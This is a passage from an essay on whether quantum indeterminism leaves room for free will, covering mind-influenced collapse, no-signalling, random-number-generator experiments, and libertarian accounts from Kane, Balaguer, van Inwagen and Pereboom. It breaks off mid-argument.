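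Suppose exactly one of about a million passwords opens a file. A quantum computer can put all the passwords into an equal superposition, each paired with a marker that reads "works" or "fails". Measuring the marker normally gives "works" about once in a million attempts, but someone who could will that result would get the password on the first attempt. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth accept such consequences in principle, along with violations of the conservation of energy. They expect nobody to notice, because they think the will acts only on superpositions smaller than a nerve cell, where noise would hide its effects.

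### Experiences that steer the result

Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that people talk about their experiences. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way blue looks. When someone writes about the blueness of the ocean, information about qualia enters the physical world. Brownstein argues that the quantum state does not contain this information and that the Born rule cannot supply it. Brownstein concludes that the Born rule needs revising and that experience must guide the outcome, either by influencing collapse or, in Bohmian mechanics, by steering the particles onto one branch of the quantum state.

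The main argument concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. If experience has no effects, a zombie would describe the colour blue exactly as a person does. In a thought experiment, Brownstein uses Bohmian mechanics to trace the particles of a zombie talking about its experiences back to their starting positions, shifts those positions at random in keeping with the Born rule, and lets everything run forward again. Brownstein predicts that the zombie will no longer say the same things. If so, the original positions must have been as special as a stroke that clears a billiard table, and the influence of experience would explain what otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence.

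The argument depends on that prediction, and no one can run the simulation to check it. If talk about colour comes from the large-scale organisation of eyes, memory and language, then most starting positions will produce it, just as a row of dominoes falls the same way even if a few have been moved slightly. Brownstein uses dominoes to argue that ordinary computers cannot have experiences that have effects, because small disturbances do not change what the computers do. The thought experiment assumes that brains differ from dominoes in this respect, which is a claim about biology.

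Brownstein also argues that a linear equation cannot account for someone who looks in a mirror and acts on what she sees, because this involves feedback. But linearity concerns how the parts of a superposition combine, and it does not rule out feedback between objects. A thermostat responds to the heat it has switched on, and its atoms obey the same linear equation.

### A signal faster than light

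All of these proposals conflict with no-signalling, and some simple numbers show how. Suppose a source sends one electron to Alice and its entangled partner to Bob. Whenever both measure spin along the vertical, one gets "up" and the other gets "down", and each normally gets "up" half the time. Now suppose Alice can raise her own chance of "up" to 60% by willing it. Bob gets "up" only when she gets "down", so

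P(Bob gets up | Alice wills up) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

P(Bob gets up | Alice does nothing) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

With 400 pairs, Bob expects 200 ups if Alice does nothing, with a standard deviation of 10. If she wills "up" throughout, he expects 160, four standard deviations lower. They can agree in advance that fewer than 180 ups means "yes". Bob would then misread the message only about one time in fifty. They could measure all 400 pairs at the same moment, so the message would reach him at once, even on Mars, which light takes at least three minutes to reach.

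Alice could still signal with a weaker influence, but she would need more pairs. If she can shift her odds by an amount b, she needs 4/b² pairs to produce a difference of four standard deviations. That is 40,000 pairs for a shift of one percentage point, and four million for a tenth of a point. No-signalling therefore requires the shift to be exactly zero.

Physicists care about this because, in relativity, two observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. If a signal reached Bob instantly according to Alice, some observers would find that it arrived before she sent it. If moving observers could send such signals too, a chain of them could bring Alice an answer before she asked her question.

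### Ways of keeping the bias

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth raise this objection themselves and accept that Alice could signal. They respond that relativity is only approximately true because it describes the objective level, while at the subjective level time is absolute, so there is always a fact about which measurement came first. This would prevent messages into the past, but it gives up one of the best-supported principles in physics to allow an effect that nobody has observed.

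They add that the mind can influence only tiny superpositions inside the brain, which would explain why nobody has received such a signal. But confining the influence to the brain is not quite enough. If, as Wigner once proposed, collapse happened only when someone became aware of a result, Alice's brain would enter a superposition of seeing "up" and seeing "down" when she looked at her device. That superposition would be entangled with Bob's electron, so she could signal to him by shifting the odds of its outcomes. A defender therefore has to say that the collapse has already happened in the device, or that the mind influences the outcomes of collapse in action but not in perception, as in the variant Chalmers and McQueen sketched. Either rule would make signalling unachievable in practice, but the theory would still allow it in principle.

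Later outcomes might instead offset any imbalance the mind causes. In *Consciousness Interferes with the Born Rule of Quantum Measurement*, Lloyd imagines a molecule in the brain that repeatedly collapses to A or B with equal odds. The mind uses a hundred collapses to send a message that happens to contain 30 As and 70 Bs. Afterwards A becomes more likely until the totals balance. Lloyd does not favour this hypothesis but thinks physicists dismiss it too quickly. The physicist Sean Carroll, answering Lloyd's question on a podcast, agreed that one can imagine such a theory but called it very strange, because later results would have to make up for those the mind had chosen.

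Offsetting the bias later does not solve the problem with Alice and Bob either. If Alice's 400 results fall within a biased stretch, Bob has read her message before later results offset the bias. The odds during that stretch would violate the Born rule even if the long-run frequencies satisfied it.

A further reply to the objection, in Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch's *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness* (2018), uses a generalised version of quantum theory in which an observer's intentions can cause departures from chance. Because a dependable departure would allow signalling, the theory predicts that the departures fade soon after anyone detects them. This would protect relativity, but an influence that disappears once someone relies on it could not explain why people raise their arms when they mean to, year after year. It is also hard to see what could count against the theory,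 since it predicts that successful experiments will fail when other people repeat them.

Carroll told another listener that there is no evidence at all that minds can shift quantum odds. Lloyd calls this factually incorrect and cites decades of experiments in which people tried to influence random-number generators.

### Trying to influence random numbers

In a typical device of this kind, a photon meets a partly reflecting mirror and has an even chance of taking either of two paths. The device records one path as 0 and the other as 1. The experimenter asks a participant to aim for more of one result and compares the totals with those expected by chance. Researchers in this field call the supposed influence micro-psychokinesis.

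In 2006 Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller combined 380 such studies from 1961 to 2004. Maier and colleagues report that the combined results departed very slightly from chance. The departure was statistically significant, but it varied a great deal between studies and was larger in smaller studies. Bösch and colleagues concluded that publication bias, the tendency to publish successes more often than failures, might have produced it.

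Selective publication can make small studies appear to show a sizeable effect and large studies a tiny one, even when there is no effect. If researchers publish only results at least two standard deviations above chance, a study with 1,000 random bits needs about 53.2% hits to be published, while a study with 100,000 bits needs only about 50.3%.

Other researchers disputed this diagnosis. Maier and colleagues also say that the features that suggested publication bias are absent from two earlier meta-analyses, one of 597 studies up to 1987 and another that added 176 more. But those meta-analyses combined quantum devices with computer algorithms. An algorithm's starting number determines its output, so an effect on it would not be evidence that minds shift quantum probabilities. Meta-analyses also cannot include unreported studies, so large repetitions with a fixed design are stronger evidence.

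The best-known attempt at a replication appeared in 2000. A Princeton University laboratory had reported a positive result from 97 participants and 2.5 million trials. It then joined research teams in Freiburg and Giessen to repeat the work with 227 participants and more than two million trials, but they did not confirm the original result. Maier and Dechamps, working on a smaller scale, found strong evidence for an effect in their first study, then strong evidence against it in their own preregistered replication.

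Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch then designed a study they hoped would be decisive. Between November 2016 and July 2017, 12,571 people in Germany, Spain and Italy took part online. Each listened to a relaxation exercise of about two minutes, meant to make them feel safe and optimistic, and then saw a hundred pictures with sounds. Just before each picture, a quantum device in Munich generated the bit that determined whether it would be pleasant or unpleasant. Maier and colleagues predicted that people in an optimistic frame of mind would see pleasant pictures more than 50% of the time.

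The researchers measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. One hypothesis was that the participants had no influence. The other was that they had a small influence, equally likely to be above or below half an extra pleasant picture per hundred. The researchers checked the results almost every week and had decided to stop once the data were at least ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. They stopped when the Bayes factor was 10.07 in favour of no influence.

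Someone who began at even odds should therefore end up about ten to one against an effect of the expected size. The raw numbers are stronger evidence than those odds suggest. With about 1.26 million pictures, the standard deviation of the overall percentage is less than 0.05 points, so even 50.2% pleasant pictures would have stood out clearly. A much smaller influence could still have escaped notice. Maier and colleagues studied a mood rather than an effort of will because the theories they were testing place the influence in unconscious states. This makes the result less relevant to someone who thinks that only a deliberate intention shifts the odds.

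After finding no overall effect, Maier and colleagues looked at how the running total had changed over time. It seemed to swing up and down faster than in a set of simulated data, and they suggested that a real influence might come and go in this way. In a commentary, Grote (2018), a physicist at Cardiff, pointed out that one simulated set is far too few for such a comparison. Grote shuffled the order of the 12,571 participants' scores a thousand times, which destroys any real pattern over time, and fitted the same kind of wave to each shuffled set as to the real data. The wave fitted 858 of the shuffled sets at least as well as it fitted the real data, and 282 of those had faster swings. The probability of getting such fast swings by chance was therefore 0.328, or about one in three, so they are not evidence of an influence.

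### The double-slit dispute

The parapsychologist Dean Radin has tested whether attention can affect the interference pattern that light forms after passing through two narrow slits. Participants alternately relaxed and directed their attention to the apparatus. Radin and his colleagues reported that attention reduced the interference by about 0.001%. The pattern reflects the odds of a photon landing in each place, so the claim is again that a mind changed quantum probabilities without physical contact.

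One of the funders of the original experiment commissioned a stricter version, which Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019) describe in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*. Radin ran the 10,000 trials without knowing the results until the analysis was complete. The trials were divided into eight sets of 1,250, some of which were sham runs that followed the same procedure with no participant present. Radin had predicted an effect in two of the sets, and neither showed one. However, a sham set gave a significant result (p = 0.021), with an apparent effect of about 0.01%, ten times larger than the one originally claimed. Walleczek and von Stillfried concluded that the method can produce apparent effects of consciousness even without a participant.

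Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) objected in a commentary with the same title. If each of eight tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. After correction for this, none of the eight results was significant, including the one from the sham run. They also said that Walleczek and von Stillfried had left out a significant result from another test, which compared how much the measurements varied instead of their averages. They counted 28 experiments of this type by their own group and others. Eleven had significant results, where chance alone would give one or two.

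In *Response*, Walleczek and von Stillfried (2020) replied that the test of variation was not part of the agreed plan, and that Radin had added it to the analysis program years after seeing the results. They rejected the correction for eight tests because each set had its own prediction. They also cited two researchers outside both groups. Nicolas Tremblay had reanalysed data from the experiment and found significant effects in control conditions. Gabriel Guerrer had attempted a replication, and his planned analysis found no effect, although analyses chosen afterwards found one.

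Radin and colleagues seem right that one result of p = 0.021 among eight is weak evidence of a fault in the apparatus. But this does not help their main claim, because the two sets where they expected an effect showed none, with or without the correction. The count of eleven successes in 28 is impressive only if the researchers fixed each analysis before seeing the data. Radin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experiments were exploratory, and choosing an analysis after seeing the data can raise the rate of false positives far above 5%. The blind test prevented such choices, and the predicted effect did not appear.

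### From outside devices to one's own brain

These experiments leave little reason to believe that people can shift the odds of quantum events around them. But Beck and Eccles, like Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, place the mind's influence inside the brain, so they can expect the experiments on devices to fail. A person can move her own arm at will but not her neighbour's, and her influence on quantum events might have similar limits.

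The comparison has a weakness, though. A person's wishes move her own arm and not her neighbour's because nerves connect her brain only to her own. No similar difference is known between a quantum event in a synapse and one in a random-number generator. Both involve the same kinds of particles, and physicists have found the same rule for probabilities wherever they have been able to check it. Anyone who thinks the rule fails in brains needs a reason, and the experiments on devices would have provided one if they had succeeded.

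The null results also do not usefully limit what a mind might do within a brain. Suppose it could shift the odds at each synapse by only a tenth of a percentage point, which the study of 12,571 people might not have detected. With a release probability of 0.3, it would have to shift about 3.4 million synapses in the same direction to change the total number of releases by four standard deviations. That is a small fraction of the synapses in a human brain, so a very weak influence could still have large effects if something coordinated it across synapses.

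Testing this directly would be extremely difficult. Even if an experimenter found that certain synapses release transmitter more often when a person intends to move, ordinary physical causes could explain it, because forming an intention involves activity throughout the brain that changes the chemistry of those synapses. To show that the Born rule had failed, the experimenter would need to know the synapse's quantum state well enough to calculate the odds the rule predicts, which nobody can do for a living cell.

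Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth therefore suggest looking for indirect signs. Their model implies that each voluntary movement begins in a single nerve cell, and they propose searching such cells for variation that no outside stimulus explains. They also discuss an experiment in which researchers tethered fruit flies in featureless white surroundings, which gave them nothing to respond to, and recorded their attempts to turn. The timing of the turns was more structured than pure randomness would produce. In 2010 Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth thought this agreed with their model. By 2012 they and Omkar acknowledged that ordinary noise in the fly's nervous system, suitably amplified, can produce the same pattern.

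## The view that physics leaves options open and the agent settles them

Most libertarians who draw on quantum mechanics accept the probabilities given by the Born rule and do not claim that the mind changes them. They hold that where the rule leaves two actions open, the person can settle which one she performs. Critics who think every act is either determined or random deny that anyone could do this, so these libertarians have to explain what makes an undetermined choice the person's own.

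### Two efforts in one will

The philosopher Robert Kane worked on the best-known version of this view for half a century. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) describes a businesswoman who, on her way to an important meeting, sees an assault in an alley. She thinks she should stop and call for help, but she also badly wants to reach the meeting because her career matters to her.

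Kane needs cases like this because of what he calls ultimate responsibility. To be ultimately responsible for an act, a person must be at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to produce it. If her character was sufficient, she must have helped form it through earlier acts. If her earlier character was sufficient for those acts, she must have helped form that too, and so on. The regress stops only if some of her acts had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these self-forming actions. Other free acts can be fully determined, so a woman who has made herself kind through hard choices may now help a stranger without inner struggle and still do so of her own free will.

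Kane suggests that the businesswoman's brain contains two connected networks of nerve cells, one fed by her moral reasons and the other by her ambitions. The conflict between them makes brain activity chaotic, and so sensitive to tiny undetermined events in the cells. Each network acts as noise that hinders the other. She has made a choice when one network reaches a threshold of activity, and until then nothing determines which one will. Kane accepts that whether brains amplify quantum events in this way is a question for neuroscience.

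He argues that the noise does not remove her responsibility. Suppose a furious husband swings his arm at his wife's glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves leave it open whether he will hit it hard enough to break it. If it breaks, blaming chance would be a poor excuse, because he did what he was trying to do. If the table had survived, that would have been mere chance, because breaking it was his only aim. The businesswoman, however, is trying to make both choices, so whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own.

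Noise in a doctor's brain makes her less able to act on her reasons, and Kane concedes that indeterminism also reduces the businesswoman's control over both things she is trying to do, helping and reaching the meeting. But he points out that the obstacle to each comes from her own wish to do the other.

The broken table shows that someone can be responsible for a result that nothing guaranteed, but it doesn't show that the businesswoman controls which effort succeeds. For example, a woman might throw two darts at once, one at a red balloon and one at a blue balloon, in a game rigged so that exactly one balloon, chosen at random, will burst. She wants to burst each balloon, and if the red one bursts, she is responsible for bursting it, even though she did not choose red over blue.

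### Choosing now or thinking again

Kane had defended the idea of two simultaneous efforts by pointing out that the brain processes many kinds of information in parallel. He gave up the idea after decades of criticism, in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism* (Kane 2021). In his new example, John is desperate for money and considering whether to steal from a church poor box. His reasons come to favour stealing, though not decisively, so he makes an effort to choose it. His moral qualms resist the effort and make its success uncertain. If it fails, he makes no choice at that moment, not even to leave the money alone, and may go on to think harder about his qualms.

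The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that if different choices could follow from exactly the same past, which one an agent makes seems to be a matter of luck. Kane replies that John, who is deciding whether to steal, could not have made opposite choices after exactly the same reasoning. He could only have chosen to steal or not yet chosen. Kane admits that some arbitrariness remains, because John's earlier reasons cannot be decisive. He calls such a choice a "value experiment", whose justification lies partly in the future.

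The change makes the view more plausible, because John never acts against the reasons that move him at the time. But the outcome still seems to depend on luck, now in whether his first effort succeeds. Suppose his effort to steal has a 0.6 chance of succeeding, and that whenever it fails he thinks again and walks away. Of a thousand Johns who start from the same point, about 600 will steal and 400 will not. Each of the 400 reasoned further before deciding, but only because his first effort failed, and nothing explains why it failed.

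### Balaguer's argument from torn decisions

Mark Balaguer's defence of libertarianism uses more ordinary cases and needs no special model of the brain. In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) defines a torn decision as one where a person has reasons for several options, has no view about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. The definition does not require the decision to be undetermined, so we know from experience that people make such decisions, perhaps several times a day. In Balaguer's example, Ralph orders chocolate pie while completely torn between chocolate and apple.

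Suppose that just before Ralph chose, the complete state of the world and the laws of nature gave each pie a probability of about 0.5, and that nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought significantly influenced which he chose. Physics might still have determined that he would choose one of these two pies and that the odds would be even. If an unconscious craving had raised the probability of chocolate to 0.8, his choice would have been only partly undetermined and, in Balaguer's view, only partly free.

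Balaguer argues that the choice was then Ralph's own, for three reasons:

1. It was conscious, intentional and purposeful, so the event was Ralph's choosing and not something that happened to him.
2. It came from his conscious reasons, which caused it without determining it.
3. Nothing else influenced which pie he chose.

Ralph did it, and nothing made him do it. Balaguer thinks this is enough for an important kind of control. The indeterminacy contributes only by ruling out an outside influence that would have destroyed that control.

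One could object that some quantum events in Ralph's brain, rather than Ralph, settled the matter. Balaguer agrees that quantum events settled it, but he assumes that a conscious choice is a brain event, and brain events are made up of quantum events. As long as the ones that settled the matter were part of the choice rather than before it, Ralph's choosing settled which pie he got.

On this view, whether the decision is Ralph's can depend on when a random event happens. A random event a millisecond before the choice began would take the decision away from him, but the same kind of event a millisecond later would be part of his deciding. He directs neither event, so it is hard to see why the second should give him so much more control. Balaguer could reply that there is no Ralph separate from the choice who would need to direct its parts. That seems right, but it supports the claim that the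 choice is Ralph's better than the claim that he controls which option he chooses.

If Balaguer's argument works, whether people have this kind of freedom depends on whether some torn decisions are undetermined in this way, which he regards as an open empirical question. He gives no weight to the feeling of being free, since he thinks our intuitions can't reveal facts about subatomic physics, just as they can't reveal how many planets orbit Alpha Centauri.

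The hardest evidence for him to explain comes from the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes, who asked people to press a left or a right button whenever they decided to. Brain activity predicted which button they would press seven to ten seconds before they were aware of deciding. But the predictions were right at most 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they came from brain areas involved in forming and storing plans. Balaguer suggests that perhaps a fifth of the participants unconsciously planned their choice in advance. If the scans predicted their choices perfectly and everyone else's only by luck, the overall accuracy would be

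0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

This would explain the result, but so would a slight bias in everyone, or a strong bias that the scanner could detect only poorly. The study therefore neither rules out undetermined decisions nor gives a reason to believe in them.

### Slack for an organism to use

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, one of Potter's co-authors, thinks that libertarians focus too much on the moment of choice. He and Potter hold that physical laws leave some outcomes open and that an animal's organisation can settle them. Evolution and learning have shaped that organisation, so a mouse that sees a hawk freezes because of what hawks have meant for mice. Many different arrangements of particles could carry the same signal in its brain, and the cells that receive the signal respond to the overall pattern.

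Mitchell also thinks that organisms can use randomness. Suppose a woman is planning a holiday, and chance events in her brain affect whether Lisbon or Naples comes to mind. She doesn't control which city occurs to her, but she judges the idea by what she likes and can afford, so her own values determine what she does with it. Dennett and Mele had each developed views of this kind, in which the important indeterminacy occurs before the choice.

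This explains well why an action belongs to the organism, but it is less clear what the indeterminacy contributes. An animal's organisation is an arrangement of particles, so it is already included in the quantum state from which a physicist would calculate the odds. Suppose that, with everything included, the probability that the mouse freezes is 0.9. The organisation has made freezing likely, but it does not settle whether this mouse freezes. If it did something further to settle that, Mitchell would have to explain how this fits with the odds, because, as Philip Goff objects, the laws of physics fix those too.

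### The person as a cause

Agent-causal libertarians think all of these accounts leave something out. If only events cause things, and all the events before a choice leave it open, nothing seems left to settle it. So they also count the person as a cause. *A New Role for Rollbacks* explains why this might help. Every event happens at some time, so earlier events belong to the past that left the choice open. A person does not happen at a time, and so might settle what the events left undecided.

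Agent-causal philosophers can give reasons a role in choice. Timothy O'Connor denies that reasons cause choices, but he says that recognising a reason "induces or elevates an objective propensity of the agent" to act (quoted in Schlosser, *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*). Randolph Clarke developed a version in which the person and her reasons cause the choice together, though he came to doubt that a person could be a cause in this basic sense. He also sees no reason why a person's causal power could not resemble that of events in some respects, which might include following the same probabilities.

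Helen Steward applies the idea to many animals as well as people. She argues that to act is to settle something, such as where one's arm will be in a second's time, so if the past had already settled everything, there would be no actions, free or unfree. She thinks the agent need only be able to refrain from acting. Like Kane in his later work, she does not think an agent must be able to make the opposite choice for the same reasons.

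Schlosser thinks that agent causation offers a credible reply to the charge of luck, but that it has a serious drawback. Causing something doesn't always mean controlling it, and calling the cause an agent doesn't explain why it should in this case. He quotes Seth Shabo's sharper complaint that "positing a causal relationship" does not turn a random outcome into an exercise of free will. Schlosser finds this uncharitable, because every theory has to take something as basic. That is a fair defence against the charge of incoherence, but agent causation still attributes to a person the power to settle an open choice without explaining how she could do so.

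### Replaying Alice's choice

Peter van Inwagen devised a thought experiment in 2000 to test whether any of this could make an undetermined act free. Alice must choose between telling the truth and lying, and nothing determines which she will do. After she chooses, God returns the universe to exactly its state just before the choice and lets events unfold again. He does this a thousand times. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* reproduces the passage in which Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after the first hundred replays. After 1,001 runs, the totals are 493 truths and 508 lies. A fair coin would give similar figures, with a typical scatter of about 16 around 500.

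Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who watched this would become convinced that the next replay was a matter of chance. The original occasion did not differ from the replays in any relevant way, so it must have been a matter of chance too. The argument has four premises:

1. Alice's choice is undetermined.
2. If her choice is undetermined, the share of truths would almost certainly settle towards some value as the replays continued.
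3. If the share would settle towards some value, then telling the truth had that objective probability before she chose, on the first occasion as on every other.
4. If an act has an objective probability beforehand, whether it occurs is a matter of chance, and the agent does not perform it freely.

It follows that Alice did not choose freely. The argument applies whether her choice was caused only by events or also by Alice herself.

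Most critics reject premise 4. Balaguer imagines a hundred replays of Ralph's decision, in which Ralph orders chocolate pie about fifty times and apple pie about fifty times. Ralph still makes the choice in every replay. Since he was torn between the two pies, we should expect his order to vary, so the variation is no evidence that someone or something else made the decision.

*Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism* (Cogley 2015) describes a case by the philosopher John Fischer that supports this reply in a different way. Suppose a woman is responsible for raising her hand. Now add a machine that works at random. Half the time it does nothing, and half the time it stimulates her brain so that she doesn't choose to raise her hand. In replays, her hand would go up about half the time. But when the machine does nothing, she seems as responsible as she was before anyone installed it.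 So an even split in the replays doesn't by itself show that she lacks control. Cogley objects that the machine prevents the woman from choosing, whereas Alice herself chooses differently from one replay to the next. This difference is important, and Fischer's case does not show that Alice has control.

### Whether the ratio has to settle

In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak accepts premise 4 for the sake of argument and disputes premise 2. The share of replays in which Alice tells the truth is expected to settle because of the law of large numbers, which applies to repeated trials that all have the same probability of success. If a biased coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, the share of heads will very probably approach 0.3 over many tosses. But the law applies to Alice only if her telling the truth has some fixed probability, which is what the replays were supposed to establish.

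Without that assumption, she argues, nothing rules out a series in which Alice lies once, then tells the truth 9 times, then lies 90 times, then tells the truth 900 times, and so on. Her share of lies is 10% after ten replays, 91% after a hundred, about 9% after a thousand and about 91% after ten thousand. The share never settles on one value, and nothing in van Inwagen's story makes such a series even unlikely. A libertarian could therefore say that free acts have no objective probability before the agent performs them.

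A libertarian who relies on quantum mechanics can't easily say this, because the standard theory gives undetermined events exact probabilities. Buchak recognises the difficulty and draws on Alan Hájek's argument that the Born rule gives the probability of a result if a certain measurement takes place, but no probability that someone will carry out the measurement. Physics might similarly give no probability for a free act. But she concedes that this may be hard to combine with the view that decisions have ordinary descriptions in terms of particles. Balaguer holds such a view, and Kane and Mitchell also place decisions in the physical workings of the brain. If a quantum event in the businesswoman's brain keeps her choice open, the standard theory gives that event an exact probability.

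Schlosser argues that libertarians need probabilities whatever physics implies. Suppose Alice judges that her reasons for telling the truth are much stronger than her reasons for lying. If she is at all rational, those reasons must make her more likely to tell the truth. The probability need not be exact and could be "about 0.8", or just higher than the probability that she lies. But any such probability raises the same worry about chance, even if the replays never settle on a ratio. Schlosser challenges anyone who disagrees to explain how reasons could have more or less influence on an undetermined choice without making it more or less likely.

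The best reply to Buchak seems to be that avoiding probabilities would protect Alice's choice from van Inwagen's argument but make it look less rational. If her share of lies could swing between 9% and 91% while her reasons stayed the same, it would be hard to say that those reasons guided her.

Pruss (2022) accepts that the ratio might settle but denies that this would count against control. Suppose that before the replays we think there is an even chance that Alice controls her choice. If one possible observation would lower our confidence, another would have to raise it. Either the ratio settles between zero and one, Alice does the same thing every time, or the ratio never settles. Pruss thinks that doing the same thing every time would suggest compulsion. A ratio that never settled would not suggest control either, since each replay wipes Alice's memory, so she could not be producing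 a pattern on purpose. Since neither alternative would raise our confidence, a settled ratio cannot lower it.

The weak point in Pruss's argument is the claim about compulsion. A doctor who gives the better drug in every replay, because she sees that it is better, seems to have excellent control. Someone who agrees can argue that making the same choice every time would be evidence of control, so an even split is evidence against it. Pruss's argument works better for torn decisions, where the agent has no decisive reason to make the same choice each time.

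*A New Role for Rollbacks* instead assumes from the start that Alice's choice has a fixed probability, and asks whether she could have produced a very different series of replays. If the probability that she tells the truth is 0.5, the chance that she does so in 600 or more of 1,001 replays is less than one in a billion. Someone who can freely choose the colour of every pixel in a picture can also produce a very different picture, because the picture is just the result of her choices. If Alice were free in the same way in each replay, it seems that she too should be able to produce a very different series.

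But the person with the picture can see the pixels she has already coloured and can aim at an overall result. The Alice in each replay doesn't know about the others, so she can't aim at a result for the whole series. It therefore isn't obvious that a predictable total makes each choice less free.

### Undetermined, random and not up to me

People on both sides sometimes confuse three descriptions of an act. An act is undetermined if the past and the laws of nature allow it not to happen. It is random, in the physicist's sense, if it has a certain probability and nothing further explains the result. It is not up to me if I do not control whether it happens. A sneeze that earlier events fully determined may still not be up to me, so an act can be outside my control without being random or undetermined.

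Van Inwagen uses the replays to argue that Alice's undetermined choice is random, and then argues that a random choice is not up to her. He can find no mistake in either step, which is part of why free will remains a mystery to him. Buchak rejects the first step. Kane and Balaguer accept that an undetermined choice can have odds, but deny that this puts it out of the agent's control. Kane adds that in ordinary speech "chance" and "luck" suggest a lack of control, while "undetermined" implies only that nothing made the result inevitable. O'Connor and Clarke can also accept the odds, and say that the result is not merely random because the agent is a further cause of it. Many compatibilists accept that a random choice would not be up to Alice.

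Whether the businesswoman's choice counts as luck depends on similar distinctions. Cogley gives the example of a golfer who hits a hole in one because a gust of wind carries the ball into the cup. The golfer was lucky because the wind helped determine where the ball went. Only the businesswoman's own mental states, such as her beliefs and desires, affect her choice, so she isn't lucky in that way. But she would not have been in control if a coin toss had determined her choice. Cogley thinks libertarians still have to explain why she is in control when her own mental states leave the result just as open.

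### The disappearing agent

Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone has the free will that moral responsibility requires, raises a related objection to event-causal views. On these views, the only causes of the businesswoman's choice are events such as her noticing the assault, her wanting to help and her wanting to reach the meeting. Together these leave open what she will do, and this is where libertarians most need her to settle the choice. But since there are no other causes, nothing settles it, and so she seems to have no role in settling it.

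Kane answers that describing a person's activity as a series of events does not remove the person. He now rejects the label "event-causal" because he thinks an agent's role involves more than having mental states that cause things. In an example by the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the companion he is holding on a rope. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire causes the fall, but he does not let go intentionally, because he is not guiding what happens. Kane understands this guidance as the activity of a complex system that corrects its errors and keeps heading towards a goal.

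The climber example shows that an agent needs to do more than have the right desires. But Kane accepts that this kind of guidance is also possible in a deterministic world. Such guidance keeps an effort directed at a goal without selecting between two goals. It explains how the businesswoman continues her effort to help, but not how she settles whether that effort succeeds.

Balaguer replies that Ralph may lack the control that agent-causal philosophers have in mind but still have another kind worth wanting, since his own conscious choice settles which pie he gets. Clarke goes further, although he worked out a detailed agent-causal theory himself, and denies that a person must be a basic cause to settle a choice. If the businesswoman's reasons cause her decision in the right way, then she makes the decision and thereby settles what she will do. Earlier events left the matter open, but it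 does not follow that she didn't settle it when she decided.

Schlosser is not satisfied with such answers. According to Cogley, he thinks the businesswoman may be able to help and also able to go on to her meeting, but she lacks the power to select which ability to exercise. The demand for this power is natural but may be impossible to meet. If she had to select an ability before deciding, that selection would be another choice, and one could ask what settled it. Agent-causal philosophers avoid the regress by saying that a person can cause a decision without first choosing to cause it. Clarke can equally say that the businesswoman can make a decision without first choosing to make it.

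So Pereboom's objection gives little reason to prefer one kind of libertarianism to the other. But it does point to something neither explains, which is why Alice lies in some runs and not in others. Whether she is a basic cause of her decision or settles it simply by deciding, she might tell the truth in 493 runs and lie in 508, and nothing about her beforehand would distinguish the runs in which she lies.

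## Whether agents could settle outcomes and leave the statistics unchanged

An agent who chose each result while keeping to the Born rule's odds might seem to avoid the trouble that comes with shifting them, but it is hard to explain why free choices would keep to those odds. In *Is quantum indeterminism relevant to free will*, Esfeld (2000) criticises the idea that intentions act through quantum indeterminism, but he points out its general attraction, which is that intentions could have physical effects without any force beyond those that physicists already recognise.

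### Wild coincidences

Derk Pereboom thinks that agent causation is coherent but that physics gives us evidence against it. Runyan quotes Pereboom's main example in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*. It involves a large class of possible actions, each with a physical component, such as a pattern of activity in nerve cells, that has a probability of about 0.32. If the laws of physics hold in brains, such components will occur on about 32% of the occasions when they could. So if agents settle whether the components occur, they must freely choose these actions about 32% of the time.

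If the actions have a probability of 0.32, the expected number in 1,000 occasions is 320, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 15. Agents who chose the actions 40% of the time would produce about 400, which is more than five standard deviations above the expected number. A rate of 35% would be harder to detect in 1,000 occasions, but over 10,000 it would produce about 3,500 actions instead of 3,200, a difference of more than six standard deviations. Any rate other than 32% would therefore be detectable given enough occasions.

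Pereboom stresses that even if an agent-cause's reasons strongly incline her towards an action, "she can choose to refrain every time". Nothing would then explain why her choices kept matching the frequency that follows from her reasons and brain states alone. Pereboom calls such a match a wild coincidence. He thinks agent-causal libertarians would do better to say that agents override the physical odds, although he doesn't find that credible either.

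### Do fixed odds constrain a choice?

In a thought experiment from 2020, Goff is about to decide whether to water his Madagascan dragon tree. Suppose the Born rule gives a 90% chance that his particles will end up arranged as they would be if he watered it. Someone then makes a million exact physical copies of him. About 900,000 copies will water the plant, and a second million would give nearly the same total. Goff argues that if the choice were entirely up to each copy, the total should not be predictable.

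The words "approximately" and "roughly" leave very little room for free choice, though one reader of the post argued that they leave enough. The number of waterings typically differs from 900,000 by only 300, so if the copies' freedom raised the rate to 90.1%, the extra thousand waterings would be noticeable.

Still, Goff's premise seems too strong. The copies are all equally fond of Susan, so even a believer in radical freedom should expect most of them to water her. But fondness can't easily explain why the rate agrees with the Born rule to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. It could if the brain state that embodies the fondness also fixes the odds, but then the copies' freedom makes no difference to the rate.

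The philosopher Barry Loewer argued in "Freedom from Physics" (1996) that free agency conflicts with quantum indeterminism as well as with determinism. Liu (2006), in *How we can be free from physics*, describes this as a "van Inwagen style" argument, after Peter van Inwagen's argument about determinism. An argument in that style might go as follows:

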